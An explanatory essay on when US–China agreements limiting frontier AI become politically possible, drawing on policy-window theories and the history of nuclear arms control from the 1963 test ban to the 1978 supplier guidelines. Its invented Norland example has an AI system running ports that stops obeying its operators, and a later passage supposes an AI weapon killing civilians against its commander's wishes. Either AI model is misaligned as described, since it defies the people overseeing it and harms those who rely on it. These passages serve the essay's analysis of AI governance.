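# When International Agreements on AI Become Politically Possible

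## What agreements, triggers and windows are

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments that governments make to one another about how they and the companies on their territory build and use AI systems. The most contested ones concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time. Governments worry that such systems could help people mount cyberattacks or engineer pandemics. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Governments have met at summits devoted to these risks since 2023, when Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park.

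International efforts to govern AI have produced many documents, but *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". It cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, all of them wealthy, were party to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. Neither the United States nor China, whose companies build the leading systems, has accepted any limit on frontier AI that the other could check. Whether they do depends partly on events and partly on conditions that change more slowly, such as who holds office, what the public thinks and whether anyone has a usable draft agreement ready.

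### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A company that holds a model back for six months of extra testing bears the resulting losses alone. Its rivals keep selling, and some of its customers, investors and engineers may leave for them. The delay may not even improve safety much, because a competitor can release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Governments reason in much the same way about armies and economies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a seven-month pause by the United States alone would use up its whole lead. When President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on an AI alert system in September 2026, Trump was wary of adding new restrictions because he did not want the United States to lose its lead, according to The Straits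 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that merely suspects its rival of pressing on will also hesitate, even if the suspicion is wrong.

An agreement lets each side slow down on condition that the other does. The condition is worth little unless each can check what the other is doing, and rivals dislike being open with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which draws on the history of weapons, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) explains that the openness that would reassure a rival can also show it where one's own forces are weak. States also need limits most during intense competition, which is when they trust each other least. CNAS concludes that arms control is the exception. With frontier AI, the secrets belong to companies as well as armies, which probably makes openness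 even harder.

### From talks to treaties

States can make looser or firmer commitments to one another. The loosest is a dialogue, in which officials meet, exchange views and perhaps agree to meet again. The United States and China have one on AI, but they call it by different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The difference matters little in a dialogue, but it could matter a good deal in a treaty that limited either "AI" or "super intelligence".

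A communication channel goes a step further, since the two sides have to settle who contacts whom and about what. An incident channel is a direct line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set one up, but in mid-November 2026 they had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

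In a political declaration, governments publicly state their intentions or the principles they accept. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A government that ignores its declaration loses some credibility but usually faces no other penalty.

A binding agreement, most often a treaty, creates obligations under international law. The other parties can treat a breach as a legal wrong and, if it is serious enough, suspend their own obligations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. But it set up no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party. The firmest commitments therefore add verification, which lets parties check that others are keeping the agreement. Under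 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the nuclear facilities of states that have promised not to build a bomb. Finke attributes the willingness to accept such unprecedented intrusion to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war.

States do not have to take these steps in order. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment rather than a treaty, but it included unusually intrusive inspections. CNAS notes that rivals have sometimes restrained themselves through tacit understandings.

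A treaty also takes time to become binding. Governments first sign it, which for most major treaties shows that they approve of the text and intend to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must also avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. A state then formally accepts the obligations by ratifying the treaty, normally after approval at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Presidents can conclude some agreements on their own authority, which is quicker, but their successors can undo these agreements more easily. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties.

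A treaty enters into force, and begins to bind the states that have ratified it, when the condition set in its text is met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years later. The United States and China, two of the 44, signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it.

A binding agreement need not be permanent, either. Finke looked at a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most set out how a single state may leave. For an agreement limiting frontier AI, Finke recommends a notice period of four months. States in the treaty would still fear losing ground to an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up and began building. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months at the fastest, so a party with a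 longer notice period might still be bound by the treaty when the outsider finished.

### What counts as a substantive agreement

Agreements on AI can take so many forms that it is easy to announce one without making clear whether it matters. A *substantive AI agreement* includes at least the United States and China, limits the development or use of advanced AI, and provides some way to check compliance.

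The definition includes the two countries because a limit that left out either of them would miss a large part of what it was supposed to cover. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof making a parallel point about weapons bans, that it is difficult to call a ban successful if most of the world ratifies it but the producers stay outside. The definition doesn't specify a legal form, so an arrangement like the Iran deal would qualify if it had the right parties, a real limit and inspections.

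Finke analyses an agreement in which China and the members of NATO accept a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of calculations used to train an AI system, and raise it in stages as conditions allow. Finke points out that this would not halt progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. It would still limit training, so the agreement would count as substantive provided the parties had some way of measuring each other's training runs.

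The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. As a full treaty, the convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and then binds those who have ratified it. Parties must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

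But the convention, though binding, is not a substantive agreement. China took no part in the negotiations, and the text barely touches the development of frontier systems. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so a company could train the largest model in history and keep it in-house without, in most circumstances, coming within the convention's scope. Parties have to assess whether certain uses call for a ban, but they do not have to ban any. Compliance relies largely on national oversight and on parties' reports about themselves. The convention may still do a lot for people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit.

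A bilateral hotline fails for nearly the opposite reason. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs through a signed memorandum in June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. It included the right parties but did not remove any missiles or forbid new ones. The planned American–Chinese incident channel is similar, since either government could honour it fully while its companies trained whatever they liked. A timely warning could still prevent a panic, and officials who are used to talking may find it easier to negotiate limits later. But the channel does not count as a limit on AI, because neither side has agreed to one.

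In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement involved the right two states and set a limit of sorts on the use of AI. It falls short only because it gave neither government a way to confirm that the other was keeping to it.

By this standard, the United States and China have no substantive agreement on AI as of December 2026. They have a dialogue and have agreed to create an incident channel. China's commerce ministry said that the first dialogue took place in September, within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month's summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced the channel and a further round of talks for November (ABC News,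 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. This is thin evidence, and it fits poorly with Trump's opposition, at the same gathering, to global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Even if the report is right, guardrails with no stated limit and no way of checking them would be only a political declaration.

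### Triggers, windows and underlying causes

Explanations of how states move from talks to agreed limits often fail to distinguish triggers, policy windows and underlying causes. A trigger is an event that, within weeks or months, changes what governments are willing to agree to. A policy window is a short period in which a major policy change is possible because a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics occur at the same time. An underlying cause acts over years and may attract no attention during that time.

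In an invented example, engineers from two countries, Norland and Sudland, meet every spring for eight years to work out how an inspector could measure the computing done in a data centre without seeing any company's code. Hardly anyone notices their work. In March of the ninth year, an AI system that runs Norland's ports stops obeying its operators, and shipping halts for six days. Sudland's ports use the same system. Both governments now say they want limits on AI, but Norland votes in October and the favourite to win has promised to sign nothing. The two governments build a treaty around the engineers' existing method and sign it in August.

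The port failure in March is the trigger, and the window runs from then until the October election. The underlying causes are the eight years of technical work and the two countries' reliance on the same software. Without the engineers' work, ministers would have spent the summer finding out whether inspection was possible at all, and the election would have come before they could reach an agreement. The port failure mattered too, because the engineers would probably have kept meeting into a tenth spring without it. Newspapers would credit the port failure because it came last and everybody saw it. An election can also open a window, as this one could have if the favourite had supported limits.

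The distinction between triggers and underlying causes matters for a common claim in this field. Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", and one of the examples is the IAEA, which grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the agency was founded in 1957, about twelve years after the bombings, which is too long for them to have been the trigger. They were an underlying cause, and to explain why governments founded the agency when they did, we have to look at the events of the 1950s. Anyone who takes this example as evidence that disasters quickly produce institutions will expect too much from the next disaster.

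Some underlying causes involve no disaster. CNAS finds that arms control often builds on earlier arms control. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible, and each Cold War treaty between the superpowers seems to have made the next more likely. If that holds for AI, a modest early agreement could matter more for the later agreements it makes possible than for its own limits. However, the evidence comes from weapons, and from cases where the first agreement did restrain something.

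Events can also close windows, sometimes after negotiators have finished an agreement. The American president Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

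## Theories of why policy changes suddenly

Carter had a finished treaty in SALT II but lost the political support he needed to ratify it. Political scientists have several theories about why such opportunities appear and disappear. Most of these theories come from studies of laws and budgets within single countries, so it is unclear how well they apply to treaties.

### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about why officials in Washington took up some issues and ignored others. Kingdon argued that advocates already had solutions they liked and waited for a problem to attach them to, and that officials rarely began with a problem and then looked for a solution.

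Kingdon described politics as three streams that flow more or less independently. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) restates his account in a more testable form. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address, perhaps because an indicator worsens or an accident happens. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard most of them. The proposals they keep tend to be technically feasible, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and able to win a majority. The politics stream includes governments, parties, interest groups and the national mood.

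A crisis or an election can open a policy window, but a clever new proposal can't do so by itself. A policy entrepreneur then has to persuade officials that a particular proposal addresses a problem that worries them, and a political leader has to gather support for it. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch. This is the main argument for drafting agreements early. According to the summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can also close because the problem seems fixed, a key official leaves or no single proposal emerges.

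On Kingdon's theory, a shock will lead to discussion but few rules if the politics are hostile or no proposal is ready. It would count against the theory if governments regularly devised major policies from scratch after a crisis, or adopted them when no policy window was open. Researchers have not always tested the theory that strictly. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. If the definitions are loose enough, researchers can fit the theory to any outcome by deciding afterwards whether all three streams were present.

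### ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of several leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November.

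Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to study the risks of frontier AI together and to meet again. Each remained free to choose its own rules, and no binding agreement followed. Around the time of the declaration, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

The problem stream was fairly well developed. ChatGPT had not caused a disaster, but the American and Chinese governments had both signed a warning of catastrophic harm.

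The policy stream contained few well-developed proposals. The open letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how one country would verify what another was doing. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement, and no proposal for an international limit came close to that in 2023. The European Union was better prepared because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Legislators could add rules for the models behind chatbots to that bill, which became law in 2024.

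But the politics stream was missing for a binding international agreement. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly because of worries about military AI, and it tightened the restrictions two weeks before the summit. Neither government was offering to limit its own companies, and Sunak was saying that Britain would not rush to regulate. Even a finished treaty with inspections would probably have failed. If the politics had been better but there was no draft, negotiators could at least have started work, though attention might have moved on before they finished.

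### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" for almost anything that draws attention to a problem. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, as quoted in *During Disaster* (2021), includes disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, thought this definition was too broad to test and still argues for a narrower one (Birkland 2018).

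Birkland's book *After Disaster* (1997) defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at practically the same time. Officials and companies therefore get no head start in shaping the story, which gives groups that had been losing the argument a better chance of being heard.

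ChatGPT was a focusing event by Kingdon's definition because it was a powerful symbol, but it is a doubtful case by Birkland's. Although everyone learned of it at once, they saw a useful product, and anyone who thought it pointed to future danger had to argue for that view. The port failure in Norland would fit Birkland's definition far better.

Birkland's theory predicts that visible harm will draw attention to a problem and strengthen advocates of change, at least where advocates have organised. The US Congress had argued for more than a decade over a comprehensive law on oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the law in August 1990. The theory can be tested because its definition of an event does not depend on the political response. Researchers can list the events that qualify and count the hearings, news stories and laws that follow.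 If these are no more frequent than in ordinary months, the theory is wrong. It is also narrower than Kingdon's theory because it does not cover policy windows opened by elections.

### Punctuated equilibrium

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why the same institutions leave a policy almost untouched for years and then overturn it. Their theory starts from the premise that presidents and legislatures can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists.

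Sometimes a single interest dominates such a community. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, and it depends on a favourable public image of the subject. The public once associated civilian nuclear power in the United States with economic progress and technical expertise. Its monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*).

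While a monopoly holds, it dampens pressure for change. When the image shifts, newcomers demand a say, and their involvement attracts more attention, which draws in more newcomers. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together in the United States, amid riots in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three trends was the primary cause.

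Baumgartner and colleagues' theory, unlike Birkland's, does not require a dramatic event. They compare policy to a sandpile that builds up grain by grain until it slides. A large change can follow from an accumulation of minor events, in which case there may be no single trigger for historians to find. The theory predicts that most yearly changes in a budget should be tiny and a few enormous, with fewer medium-sized ones than a bell curve would give. Budget changes that followed a bell curve would be evidence against it. However, even if the prediction proved correct, it would not help anyone predict the year of the next large change.

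An AI treaty would have to overcome the image of AI as a technology race. Officials who think of AI mainly in terms of trade and national advantage have little reason to propose limits, so it may matter that the American and Chinese governments held their September 2026 dialogue on AI within trade talks.

### Critical junctures

Historical institutionalists study how past decisions narrow later ones, and they call the periods when those past decisions were still open "critical junctures". Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they are before or afterwards. The period only has to be short compared with its legacy, so a decade could be a critical juncture if its effects last a century.

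One example is the side of the road people drive on, where millions of drivers now follow a choice that a few powerful people made. After some years of confusion in France, Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to much of Europe.

Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to compare how critical two moments were. If P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards, part of their measure is

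(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁).

A decision that raises the probability of a treaty from 10 to 60 per cent scores 0.33. A last-minute decision that raises it from 90 to 95 per cent scores 0.05, even though newspapers would cover it more. The full measure also gives more weight to effects that last a long time relative to the juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen want historians to be clear about what they are claiming, but don't expect them to calculate scores.

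Critical juncture theory explains sudden change by leaders' choices, whereas Kingdon mostly explains how issues reach leaders. An outcome that had been growing steadily more likely whatever anyone decided, like the slide of a sandpile, does not qualify. A moment is also not a critical juncture if leaders had no workable alternative, or if their successors easily reversed the choice.

### From national politics to treaties

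Kingdon studied Congress and the presidency, but no single body sets the agenda for the world. Governments discuss AI at summits, in the United Nations and in bilateral talks, and an advocate whom one forum ignores can try another. Baumgartner and colleagues describe American campaigners turning to different states and courts in much the same way. Switching forums helps less with treaties, because a substantive AI agreement needs the consent of the United States and China wherever it begins.

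The theories also assume a fairly free press and contested elections. Herweg and colleagues think a modified version of Kingdon's framework can describe autocracies. A government that controls the media can ignore a disaster, and warnings have to come mostly from officials or people close to the leader. Those officials will be more willing to report a problem that government policy did not cause. If this holds for China, Chinese officials might report an accident at an American company to their leaders more frankly than one at a company their own government had promoted.

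Countries can reach an agreement only when their policy windows are open at the same time. Suppose that two governments are each receptive to an agreement a fifth of the time, independently of each other. Both would then be receptive 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Over ten years, each government would be receptive for 24 months, but they would overlap for only about five. Those five months might also be split into periods of a few weeks, too short to negotiate anything. If a third government, independent and equally receptive, also had to agree, all three would be receptive at once only 0.8 per cent of the time.

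A shared shock can make two governments more likely to be receptive to an agreement at the same time. In an invented example, such a shock dominates politics a tenth of the time, and each government has an 80 per cent chance of being receptive during it and about a 13 per cent chance otherwise. Each is receptive a fifth of the time overall, but both are receptive 8 per cent of the time, twice as often as if their receptive periods were unrelated. This may be one reason why damage that crosses borders seems to have helped some past disasters lead to treaties. Real governments can also persuade each other, and a shock could push them apart if one wants limits and the other decides to move faster.

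Congress can pass a law while the public is still angry, and the law then takes effect, but a signed treaty must still be ratified. Norland and Sudland signed their treaty in August, but in October Norland's voters chose a new government, which could decline to ratify it. Governments can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but a new government can usually end that too.

Kingdon's framework works best as a set of questions to ask about each government separately. It is much less useful for predicting whether two governments will be ready for an agreement at the same time, or stay ready long enough to reach one.

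### Knowing a window when it is open

A sceptic could object that scholars find policy windows by picking out big changes and then describing the months before them. The claim that a treaty needs a window would then be true by definition and useless for deciding what to do next.

Capoccia and Kelemen don't define a critical juncture by its result, and they argue that an institution can pass through one and come out unchanged. Historians who ignore these near misses will end up with a biased set of cases. Capoccia's study of Europe between the world wars included them by comparing democracies that collapsed with others that survived their crises. To show that something was a near miss, a historian needs evidence that leaders had another option, considered it and narrowly rejected it. Archives may hold as much about the options leaders rejected as about the ones they chose.

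By this standard, the Bletchley summit probably did not come close to producing a binding agreement. There is no public sign that American or Chinese leaders seriously considered accepting limits there.

This answer is more useful to historians than to negotiators, who can't read the other side's internal papers. Negotiators could still write down in advance what they would accept as evidence of an open window, such as a new government or a senior minister who publicly backs a limit, so that they could at least find out if they were wrong.

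### Risk awareness moments

*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, by Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to adapt these ideas to AI. It describes a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about AI's risks that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". Extreme measures are those that politicians now find almost unthinkable, or very burdensome ones, such as monitoring exactly how companies use their largest computing clusters.

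The concept does not specify what causes the concern, which could be an AI weapon that kills civilians against its commander's wishes, a persuasive film, or a steady run of alarming research results. Concern can build gradually, which makes the concept closer to the sandpile than to the *Exxon Valdez*. Concern is also always specific to an audience. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried, whereas a treaty would need worried people in at least two governments. They would also have to be worried about the right thing. Guest points out that the public could come to fear AI in nuclear weapons systems without fearing more general systems that pursue the wrong goals.

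By definition, a risk awareness moment happens only once extreme measures are possible, so unlike a warning shot, it can't fail to change minds. Guest sees this as an advantage, because it lets people discuss policies for that situation without arguing about what counts as a warning shot. But the definition also makes the moment very hard to recognise at the time.

Guest does not think awareness of the danger is enough. Governments may be unable to act quickly, and an AI system powerful enough to frighten them might be nearly powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. Some leaders will understand the danger and decide that the benefits are worth the risk. The United States and China could both want to regulate training and still fail to agree because each expects the other to cheat. More alarm will not solve that problem unless someone has worked out how the two countries could check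 each other's compliance.

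## Nuclear crises and the arms control that followed

The Cuban missile crisis is a standard example of a scare that led rivals to agree. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to nuclear war. Within ten months they agreed on a hotline and on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* calls the crisis a "major impetus" for the test-ban talks.

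The claim that the crisis caused these agreements has three premises:

1. The crisis frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.
2. Their fear changed what they were willing to accept.
3. Without the crisis, there would have been no agreement.

### From October 1962 to August 1963

On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, both leaders wrote that they wanted to return to disarmament. In a message quoted in an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kennedy named the test ban as a priority "as we step back from danger". On 12 December the United States proposed a direct line between the two capitals. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, according to the Stanley Center (2020), an American foundation, and the two governments signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June.

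The test ban took longer. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler" question of testing, and he offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy asked for eight to ten in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and the talks stalled over the number. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy called for a fresh effort in a speech at American University in Washington. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text ten days later. Their governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

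### Whether fear changed their positions

Both leaders were probably frightened. *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, sent for the New Year, called for urgent work on problems that could cause new crises. Leaders have reasons to sound peaceable in letters to each other, so the hotline is better evidence, because the Soviet position on it changed. In July 1962 Soviet diplomats had proposed better communications between heads of government, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They offered them only as part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, which had no realistic chance. After the crisis they accepted the hotline by itself.

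The crisis had exposed a problem that both governments could fix without giving up anything they valued. Messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his letter of 28 October read out on Moscow radio to save time. In the memorandum, which FAS reproduces as *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government promised to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

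We can compare what the two leaders offered on a test ban before the crisis with what they signed after it. On 28 September 1962, more than two weeks before Kennedy saw photographs of the missiles, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). His condition was that both sides also stop testing underground for five years while they negotiated a permanent ban. If the negotiations failed and the United States resumed underground tests, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test anywhere.

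Kennedy replied on 8 October that he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that might lapse in this way. But he wrote in the same *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that they were "within striking distance" of a ban in the three environments, and he wanted it by 1 January. A draft text already existed. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, the American negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, insisted on presenting a draft dated 27 August 1962.

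Khrushchev's terms of September 1962 differed from the treaty of August 1963 mainly in requiring a five-year halt to underground tests. He dropped that requirement in July 1963, more than eight months after the crisis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a history based on declassified American documents, reports that he had rejected a limited ban out of hand until late that spring. His first concession after the crisis, an offer of inspections in December, led nowhere. It wasn't new either, since Soviet negotiators had usually offered about three inspections a year before they withdrew the idea in late 1961. Fear may well explain the December offer, but it is a poor explanation of the July decision that produced the treaty.

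### Fallout, inspections and China

The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, local time, in a test called Castle Bravo. Burr and Montford give its yield as 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The testers had expected 8 megatons. The explosion contaminated around 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger human life. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them. Protest spread around the world, and by May President Dwight Eisenhower was complaining to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

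Castle Bravo fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but the treaty came more than nine years later, so it was an underlying cause rather than a trigger. The test also shaped what the treaty covered. In his letter of 8 October, Kennedy singled out explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water because those were the ones that added to fallout. The treaty even forbids an underground explosion if its radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders.

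The three powers had negotiated in Geneva since October 1958, and all of them had stopped testing while they talked. Their experts had agreed that summer that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake, and telling them apart might require an inspection on site. For years the Americans asked for 20 inspections annually, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year.

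That estimate depended partly on a mistake. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures, but the American work was so secret that a review took several years to find the error. With only fifty unexplained tremors a year, ten inspections would have given the same coverage. A correct figure might not have saved a complete ban, though, because Khrushchev objected to having inspectors at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

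Leaving out underground tests avoided the dispute. A government could detect tests in the other three environments from outside the testing country, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It provides for none, and it lets a party leave on three months' notice, according to the text in *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so again in 1961. Khrushchev refused both times and did not accept this solution until 1963.

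Khrushchev's quarrel with China is the most likely reason he agreed to the treaty when he did. Harriman reported from Moscow on 18 July 1963 that the quarrel was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation", according to the Office of the Historian's second *Editorial Note*. In Harriman's view, Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would stand alone in refusing. Harriman was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, and Khrushchev gave him other reasons too. Khrushchev opened the talks by speaking about the burden of military spending, as Harriman recorded in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

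Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). If he meant it, the agreement that people credit to a fright over Cuba was, for him, largely about China. It failed in that purpose, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

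The crisis may have contributed indirectly. Chinese leaders mocked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba, which worsened their quarrel with Moscow and gave him more reason to want the treaty. But the quarrel began before the crisis, and Moscow had already stopped helping the Chinese nuclear programme.

### Three crises in one negotiation

Two other crises set back the test-ban talks. By the spring of 1960 negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban with a temporary halt to small underground tests. They left the number of inspections and the length of the halt to be settled at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared. In September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin, Khrushchev resumed testing. The two sides carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

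Superpower crises therefore set the talks back twice and may have helped them once. The Cuban crisis may have differed because it brought the leaders closer to war, or because it ended in a bargain that both kept, but three cases are too few to tell.

The premise that there would have been no agreement without the crisis is the weakest of the three. A draft existed, and the leaders disagreed on one condition. But they had also come close in 1960, and the letters of autumn 1962 might have led to another failure. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the crisis and public anger about fallout together made both powers eager to ease tensions. That seems about right. The crisis turned the hotline into a separate proposal and led to its signing. It probably sped up the test ban, but other causes determined what the treaty contained and perhaps whether there was one.

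### The agreements of 1968 to 1978

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to build nuclear weapons. Ireland had been proposing something similar at the United Nations since 1958, so no crisis started the process, but China's test in 1964 sped it up by making it more urgent to Washington. Negotiators settled the substance between August 1966 and January 1968, according to the National Security Archive (2019). They were able to do so largely because the United States gave up its plan for a nuclear force shared with its European allies, which Soviet leaders feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan rejected the treaty, and St. Louis Public Radio (2013) reports that they objected because it did not limit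 the weapons of the existing nuclear powers.

The SALT I agreements of May 1972 were the first to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces. One froze the number of missile launchers and the other restricted defences against missiles. In this case a crisis caused delay. Washington and Moscow announced talks on 1 July 1968, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the talks did not open until November 1969. The underlying reasons for the agreements were that the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles and that both sides faced the enormous cost of defending against them. Satellites could by then count launchers from orbit, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. As in 1963, the negotiators limited only what they could check without inspectors. They left out the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and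 both sides went on to add thousands.

The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war came out of the same talks, in a year without a crisis. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, but such accidents influenced the agreement's contents more than its timing. Each side must tell the other at once about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. It must also warn the other if its radars pick up unidentified objects, or if it plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory towards the other country. The planned American–Chinese channel for AI incidents has no comparable public list of events that would require a call.

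India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Within a year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, were meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They published their guidelines in 1978. India's test is the clearest trigger in this history because it started the London meetings, but the suppliers already had earlier work to build on. A committee of NPT members had been working since 1971 on a list of equipment that should be sold only under safeguards.

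The suppliers started quickly partly because their guidelines were not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them. The guidelines also restrained other countries' nuclear programmes much more than the suppliers' own.
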